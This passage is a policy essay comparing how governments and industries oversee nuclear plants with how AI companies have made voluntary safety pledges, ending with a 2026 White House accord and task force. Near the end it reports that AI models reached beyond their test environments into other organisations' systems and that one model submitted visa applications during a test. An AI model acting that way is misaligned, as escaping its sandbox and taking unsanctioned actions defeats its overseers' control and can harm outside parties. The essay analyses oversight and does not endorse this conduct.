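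State governments also took part in licensing. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of the licensing process, found that an increase of one standard deviation in state participation was associated with a 9 percent longer wait for an operating licence. Reactors that had gone through longer reviews also had fewer reportable safety events in operation. The study controlled for many other differences between plants, but this correlation doesn't establish that longer reviews made reactors safer. Longer reviews may have caught faults, or the companies that took more time over their applications may have been more careful.

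### The plants that checked themselves

The AEC could build and close its own plants much faster. Between 1950 and 1953 it carried out a $3 billion expansion for the hydrogen bomb, which included five reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina and two very large ones at Hanford. It needed money from Congress but no licence, and it held no hearings like those for the Fermi reactor. Buck records that one of Johnson's first acts as president was to order a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors. A regulator trying to close four private reactors would have had to give reasons that would hold up in court.

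Johnson closed those reactors because the country had enough plutonium and he hoped the Soviet Union would make similar cuts. The government was much less ready to use its power over its own plants to make them safer. Hanford released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and the early 1970s (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American commercial power plant, released about 15. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hanford because workers there dissolved used fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which power plants do not do. Most of the iodine also escaped before 1948, during the rush to build the first bombs.

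Other releases are harder to excuse. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Nobody warned the people downwind. They learned of it in 1986, when local pressure led the Department of Energy to publish thousands of pages of old records. In 1973 an underground tank at Hanford leaked about 115,000 gallons of radioactive waste over roughly seven weeks. Workers recorded the falling level in the tank, but no one acted on the readings.

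Government plants other than Hanford also had problems. Plutonium caught fire in 1957 and 1969 at Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that made the cores of nuclear weapons. In 1983 the government disclosed that more than two million pounds of mercury had escaped or gone missing at Y-12 in Oak Ridge, most of it decades earlier. The government's production reactors at Hanford and Savannah River also lacked the thick containment buildings that almost always surrounded commercial power reactors to hold in radiation after an accident.

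When Congress split the AEC in 1974, it gave private reactors a separate regulator but left the weapons plants under the oversight of the development agency, which also ran them.

Courts and prosecutors did eventually enforce environmental law at the government plants. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled, in a suit by environmental groups, that Y-12 had to obey the federal hazardous waste law. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, and its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. But these cases dealt with chemical waste and pollution, and no outsider had legal authority over the plants' nuclear safety.

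### Windscale

Britain had a similar problem and dealt with part of it much sooner. On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, discovered a fire in one of two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. They had been heating the reactor's graphite to release stored energy, a routine operation that went wrong. They put out the fire with water the next day. Radioactive iodine drifted over the countryside, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

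The Windscale plant, where a reactor caught fire in 1957, belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body that designed, ran and inspected its own reactors. William Penney, who led the inquiry into the fire, had built Britain's bomb and sat on the Authority's board. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary of the inquiry's report, and the full version stayed secret until 1988. Macmillan did not want to give Congress reasons to doubt British competence while Britain was seeking American nuclear cooperation.

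Parliament nonetheless passed a licensing law in 1959, which led to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. The new inspectors oversaw civilian power stations, most of which belonged to a nationalised electricity board. A state-owned reactor could therefore need a licence from another part of the state. But the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. That site came under licensing only in 1971, when a new state-owned company took it over, and Britain's weapons factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield followed in 1997.

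### A board that could recommend

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 finally drew attention to the American weapons plants. Like the Chernobyl reactor, Hanford's last production reactor used graphite and had no containment building, and the Department of Energy shut it down in January 1987. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported that year that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. By the summer of 1988, the Savannah River reactors had also stopped.

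In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members, with the Senate's consent. The board reviews the design and operation of defense nuclear plants, and can hold hearings, demand documents and station staff at the sites. If it finds a problem, it sends the energy secretary a recommendation. The secretary must publicly accept or reject it, normally within 45 days, and then submit a plan for carrying out whatever was accepted. If the danger is immediate or severe, the board also sends the recommendation to the president.

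The board cannot order a plant to close, fine a contractor or withhold a licence. The energy secretary makes the final decision on its recommendations, so safety experts cannot halt weapons production by themselves. Secretaries have accepted most of the recommendations, which suggests that publicity has some influence. But in 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's rights by law the following year. A private utility that tried to keep out the NRC's inspectors would risk losing its licence.

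### Ownership or secrecy

The weapons plants differed from private reactors in too many ways besides ownership to show that governments regulate other people well and themselves badly. The plants were older, they handled more dangerous chemicals, and their managers worked under pressure to produce bombs. Above all, they were secret, so neighbours could not object to releases they had never heard of. A private company making weapons material under the same secrecy might have behaved no better.

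The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that David Lilienthal once led, partly separates the two explanations. Its nuclear plants are government-owned but make civilian electricity without military secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act defines every government agency other than the regulator as a "person", so TVA needs a licence like any private utility. By August 1985 it had closed all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and it could not restart them without the NRC's approval. The first restarted in 1988, and one stayed shut until 2007. The regulator could hold a government owner to its rules because the law let it withhold permission.

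TVA and Britain's state-owned power stations suggest that a government can own a dangerous technology and still put it under an outside authority. It has to pass a law to do so, because ownership lets it give orders but does not create an outside inspector. Similarly, if the US government took over AI companies, it could order them to stop a training run, but setting up an independent body to check the models would still require an act of Congress.

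A government owner can also escape regulation through legislation, as TVA did when Congress exempted its Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act after courts ruled that the dam violated it. The political scientists James Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded from similar cases in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation might be incompatible. They suggested that a state wanting to regulate an industry strictly may do better to leave it in private hands.

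### Testing the idea on power plants and water companies

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this idea on thousands of ordinary facilities. They reasoned that public managers often have to win political support for the money that compliance costs, while private managers can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Punishment also works less well on public bodies, because the public pays the fines and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to shut down the Navy. Regulators would therefore expect to achieve less by penalising public bodies, which would have less reason to obey.

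For air pollution, the study compared violations and penalties at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For drinking water, it compared them at 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89 percent of the utilities. The statistical models controlled for facility type or size, local incomes, state and year, among other factors.

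| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | about 9% more likely | yes |
| Serious clean air violations | about 20% more likely | yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | about 1% less likely | no |
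| A fine after a clean air violation | about 20% less likely | yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | no |

The failures to test or report are probably the best guide to how managers behave, because testing and reporting depend on a utility's staff, while a utility can break a health limit because its river is dirty. The percentages make the gaps look bigger than they are, since a public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break clean air rules in a given year. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to every type of large polluter, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

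This supports the view that public ownership weakens regulation somewhat even without military secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about weapons plants. Only 137 of the 8,388 facilities in the study belonged to the federal government, and most of the other public ones were local, such as city water departments. A small town that cannot afford a new filter is in a very different position from a department that spends billions on plutonium. Federal facilities also had more violations, but the results for penalties were mixed when the study separated the levels of government. Konisky, quoted in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), also warned against simplistic conclusions.

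### Profit and safety at private reactors

Owners with a stronger profit motive might also cut corners. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 power reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The buyers had to sell power at market prices, so they kept any savings and lost money whenever a reactor was idle.

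Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of nationwide trends and of any fixed differences between the two groups. The measures included unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved after the sales, even though earlier research had found that output at these reactors rose by 10 percentage points. But unsafe events are rare, so the estimates were noisy, and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

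Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, rechecked the result for unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms in the same journal. A cautious reading is that the sales did not measurably reduce reactor safety and may have improved it slightly.

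The study does not compare state and private ownership. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) notes that the sellers were investor-owned utilities, so private owners ran the reactors before and after the sales. The study does help show how profit can encourage safety. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so every day of lost output is costly, and an accident or serious violation can keep a plant closed for months. Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants. Since the law limits what owners pay for a catastrophe, profit alone would not make them careful enough.

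The quality of the NRC's oversight also varies. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the agency tends to send less experienced inspectors to reactors far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The gain is small, but they estimate that it prevents about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry.

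The NRC had been licensing and inspecting private reactors for four years when one partly melted down at Three Mile Island. Dubin and Rothwell write that the accident showed a utility could lose more from a nuclear accident than the public did. The accident also threatened the business of every other company with a reactor, and within months the industry was setting up its own inspections.

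## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island happened on 28 March 1979. By that December, American power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they run and pay for. INPO inspects and grades their reactors but has no legal power. It is probably the best-known case of a private industry policing a dangerous technology, and people who want AI companies to inspect each other often cite it.

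### Founding

At a meeting in March 1980, William Lee, the first chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told federal regulators how the institute began. According to the transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), many people in the industry realised in April and May 1979 that they needed a way to help each other with safety. Lee said they had equated safety with obeying the regulations, and the accident had proved them wrong. An industry committee on the accident then recommended setting up the institute, according to an account published by the National Academies.

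The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reported that October. It wanted strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies were to write standards for management and operating procedures, arrange independent evaluations, and collect and share operating experience from every plant. Each company was also to have a separate safety group reporting to senior managers. The commission suggested that the "recently created" INPO might do some of this work. So the companies had started to police themselves before the commission told them to, though they knew it was investigating them.

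INPO's budget for 1980 was $11 million. Each share of the fees was about $39,000, and a company paid one share to join, another for each site and half a share for each reactor. By March 1980, 54 of roughly 64 eligible companies had paid and none had refused. The board considered 107 candidates for president and chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. He had 36 staff, 11 on loan from power companies, and had already held one trial inspection.

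The members included private companies, customer-owned cooperatives and public bodies such as TVA. They all joined on the same terms, so ownership made little difference to whether an operator accepted inspection by its peers.

### How an inspection works

INPO had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget by 2010, when a presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered it as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes the process at a time when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

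1. Every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other power companies for that inspection only.
2. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. It watches operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, engineering, training and the way staff correct mistakes.
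3. After one or two more weeks of review, INPO gives the company a confidential report. The company replies with a plan for fixing the problems.
4. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of plants get a 1, between 40 and 50 percent get a 2, and most of the others get a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.
5. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1.
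6. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looks at the grades and charges better plants lower premiums.
7. If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it notifies the NRC, which can order the reactor to close.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces a legal minimum, whereas the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) compares each plant with the best practice in the industry. Much of the pressure comes from the meeting of chief executives. An industry official told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

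The insurance first covered the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident. Under the 1980 plan, it would pay $2 million a week for a year, starting six months after the accident, and $1 million a week for a second year. The premium was about $1.7 million per reactor per year. Members might also owe more if another member had an accident, so each had a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants. INPO's leaders told the NRC that making membership a condition of insurance from the start could break antitrust law. Under the insurer's later rules, a company could leave INPO if it could show it had equivalent oversight, but none had tried by 2011.

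INPO used nearly all of these methods at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO sent more inspectors and letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC, which alone could make the company keep its reactors closed, to order a shutdown in 1987. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it. INPO also did much to remove several of the company's top managers, who lost their jobs after the panel's criticism.

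### Results, and how much credit INPO deserves

American reactors became much more reliable. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990, 88 percent in 2000 and 91 percent in 2010. *Changing Business as Usual* also reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and a sixfold fall in collective radiation rates since the 1980s.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, which The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits with bringing more regulation and greater enforcement. The same article traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. Electricity deregulation may also have helped, although most of the rise in output came before the wave of reactor sales.

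Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO and the NRC regulated them all, so researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing reactors inside and outside INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Without a comparison group, an estimate like this depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

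Regulators' opinions offer some further evidence. For *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's audit office, the GAO, interviewed NRC staff who had run special inspections of how companies managed their plants. They considered INPO's evaluations similar to their own but more comprehensive. The NRC had increased these inspections from three plants in 1979 to ten in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing the same job. More recently, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

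Praise of this kind can weaken the public regulator. Nieh has justified a plan for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO's threats depend partly on the NRC, so a smaller NRC might make INPO less effective too.

Inspecting management also has limits. In 1985 a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied cooling water to the steam generators at Davis-Besse in Ohio. An NRC team had inspected the plant's management the previous summer. After the failures, the NRC switched to inspections that included the hardware. In 2002 workers at the same plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The damage had built up over several years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

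INPO probably made reactors safer, since it found real problems and got companies to act on them. Peach Bottom is better evidence for this than the national figures, because INPO's complaints led to the plant's shutdown and its panel helped remove the managers. But INPO worked through the NRC in that case, so we cannot infer from it what INPO would have achieved alone.

### The secret reports

Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that INPO's inspection results would be part of the public record. Lee then said that each company would decide whether to publish its own results, and that every company he had asked planned to. INPO later kept its reports confidential. NRC inspectors could read them at the plants but could not take copies.

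GAO found that the NRC's reliance on INPO's private warnings had reduced what the public knew. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case involved badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, which could have made it harder to shut a reactor down safely. Other plant operators learned of the problem, but people living near their plants might not have. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

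Critics also doubted whether the NRC used the INPO reports it could see. In 1990 a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had not reviewed some of INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before granting it a full-power licence. The NRC then required its inspectors to read every evaluation. Even so, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public assessments. The group reviewed 56 reports, according to the trade newsletter article *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. It found that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half the shortcomings INPO had identified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

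INPO's officials argued that staff would be less candid if the public could read its findings. They said companies would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements, and INPO would turn into another regulator. A federal court accepted part of this reasoning in 1990, when it ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on plant incidents. The argument is plausible for interviews and grades, but weaker for equipment failures such as a faulty valve, because companies still had to report such incidents to the NRC, which already published those reports.

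INPO could also be slow to deal with its worst members. More than two years passed between its first warnings about Peach Bottom and the shutdown. TVA was also a member when it had to shut down its reactors in 1985. INPO's defenders reply that the firing of the managers at Peach Bottom taught the industry to take INPO seriously. INPO has given no grade 5 since the late 1980s, which fits that account, but it awards the grades itself and the public has no way to check them.

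The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

### Why the companies went along with it

The fullest account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which drew on more than a hundred interviews. Rees found that before Three Mile Island each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident persuaded the companies that an unsafe operator threatened all of them, because another meltdown might turn the public against nuclear power. He also found that INPO worked through shared ideas about what a responsible operator should do. His term for this was "normative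 systems". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists it among four themes he found in the Kemeny recommendations, along with management involvement, learning from experience and professionalism.

Aashish Reddy notes in a blog post on AI liability that every licensed operator had to help pay for a major accident at any plant, and argues that INPO emerged partly for this reason.

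The utilities also had few secrets to protect from each other. Most of them were local monopolies in 1979, so a utility in North Carolina lost no customers by telling one in Pennsylvania how to maintain a pump. Oil companies, by contrast, compete with each other, and the Deepwater Horizon commission warned that they might not want a rival's engineers to see their technology.

This condition may matter less than it first appears, because INPO kept inspecting the reactors that utilities sold after deregulation, even though the buyers competed with each other. However, the buyers sold identical electricity and mostly used reactors designed by other firms. They competed on cost, so a better maintenance routine had some commercial value, but none of them depended on a secret reactor design.

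Finally, INPO had the backing of a regulator with binding authority. The Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes without such backing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which the SEC's chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities also promised to manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam failed at a TVA-owned plant in Tennessee and released over a billion gallons of ash. Public ownership of the plant did not make up for the lack of regulation.

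New reactor companies have been less willing to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers, although another hoped to join in 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of the newcomers have only designs so far, and they were not operating reactors when the Three Mile Island accident happened. They may still join once they need insurance, because insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor.

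### Would it work for AI companies?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study nuclear power and aviation for lessons on AI. They conclude that voluntary industry bodies can serve an important function by using companies' own expertise and resources. They make recommendations to both the industry bodies and national regulators.

AI companies' fates are only partly linked. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals, because switching models is much easier than replacing a nuclear plant. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection. AI companies compete for the same customers with training methods they keep from each other, so a visiting team of peers could learn things worth a great deal of money. The government also could not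 back such a team the way the NRC backs INPO, because no American company needs a federal licence to train a model.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that AI companies set up a mutual insurer to create some of the shared fate they lack. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Because the members' money would be at risk, each would have a reason to worry about the others' mistakes. There may be a gap for such an insurer to fill. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that a market for AI insurance is only now emerging and that some major insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies.

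The main difficulty would be getting the most reckless AI company to join the mutual. A nuclear operator that left INPO risked losing its insurance and would still have had to satisfy the NRC. An AI company could stay out and keep releasing models, unless a law or its customers required it to be insured.

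## Company pledges to the White House, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 an AI company could refuse to let outsiders test its models. The government did not own the models and could not withhold a licence for them, so the White House asked companies for pledges. Companies have made three main rounds of voluntary pledges: to President Biden in 2023, at a meeting of governments in Seoul in 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026.

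### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), the aim was to ensure that AI products are safe before release. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the eight things they promised to do:

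1. Test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders. The dangers included help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models controlling other systems by themselves.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal employees.
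4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their systems.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand AI.

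The July promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. They therefore didn't require a company to test a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 before releasing it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so the promises also applied to new models from companies that trailed the leaders.

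Much of the wording was vague. Companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, which a company could claim to have done by hiring one more person. They also said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### Why the White House began with promises

Biden got the companies' promises quickly because he could ask for them without a vote in Congress, a budget or a new agency. Trump got his accord even faster, meeting the executives and publishing the signed text on the same day.

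The companies had their own reasons to agree. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal without making legal risk their main concern. A company can also follow the same practices in countries with different laws.

Signing may also give a company some influence over later laws. In June 2026 OpenAI went further and published its own blueprint for a federal law, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two members of Congress, one from each party, were circulating a draft bill at the time.

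Promises can also help companies put off a law, because legislators who see an industry acting may decide to wait. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. It is hard to tell a company's motive from its signature, because a company that wanted a good law and one that wanted no law would both have had reasons to sign.

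### Did the companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. The promise about risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then searched for evidence in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

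The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight promises, so most of the promises could be kept and documented.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores probably understate what the companies do, because they had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also build few models of their own. But outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether the companies kept the promise. In the atomic program, by contrast, the FBI checked contractors' employees itself, so the government did not have to rely on a company's assurances.

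The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed in the first round and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They were also among the biggest AI developers, with the most staff to run tests and write reports, and they might have done much of this work without the pledges. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

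The researchers blame the design of the pledges for much of this uncertainty, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments define success precisely, fit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify the results. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report listing what it has done about each promise.

### Seoul, May 2024

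At the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments, companies signed their own promises, which went further than those of 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

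A promise not to build a dangerous model has a similar aim to the rule that a reactor cannot run without a licence. But the Atomic Energy Commission decided whether a private reactor was safe enough, while under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it.

Chinese companies could sign the Seoul commitments, which was one advantage over an American law. The 20 companies that signed included MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, as well as OpenAI and Google. The Baruch Plan needed governments to agree, and it failed. Private ownership may have made agreement easier in Seoul, because a company can sign a promise without binding its government.

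But signing placed little burden on the companies. By November 2025, eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a safety framework.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The other twelve companies published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from how industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance handle risk. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

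Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have written a much stronger framework using existing practices.

The frameworks were weakest on promises that would have restricted what the company could do. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not specify who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could do the same without breaking their promises. Some companies had also weakened later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

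Few companies had anyone whose job was to check the people making these decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The Kemeny Commission had asked power companies for a similar check after Three Mile Island.

SaferAI's standard is demanding. The nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods and AI companies only a few years, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also graded what the frameworks commit companies to, not what the companies do, so a company with a poor framework might still be careful in practice. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of action, so the two sets of results are hard to compare, and a median of 18 percent on the Seoul frameworks does not mean that companies kept fewer of their promises after 2023.

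Neither study could look inside the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outside reviewers should check whether companies follow their own frameworks, because this is often unclear. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The next round of pledges followed a series of accidents. During 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computer systems. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reported that many of the executives who came to Washington on 29 September had called for AI development to slow down.

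That day Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered the government that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), so the accord's name does not limit it to machines smarter than people. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

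Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
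3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it commits the companies to them whether or not that happens.

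Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and created no new requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump suggested that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The commission would be the most obvious federal agency to pursue a company that advertised its safety promises and then broke them.

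A moral obligation can still influence companies if breaking it is embarrassing enough. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, also relies on embarrassment, but an insurer and the NRC back it. The accord has no such backing, and it doesn't give companies grades that could embarrass them. Each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's board rather than to an industry body or a regulator.

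### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with three other officials as vice chairs. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Congress has given the Force no legal authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

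The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first steps. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control over models. It set up a working group on the accord under Clayton and the national cyber director. It put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

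The Force had already issued a warning that week, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Its leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". No law allowed the Force to fine a company for reporting late. But an official such as Michael may not need one, because the Defense Department buys AI and can switch suppliers.

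On 3 December the Force met the companies again, and they agreed on dates for the September promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list, which has SpaceX where the September accord had xAI. Both are Elon Musk's companies.

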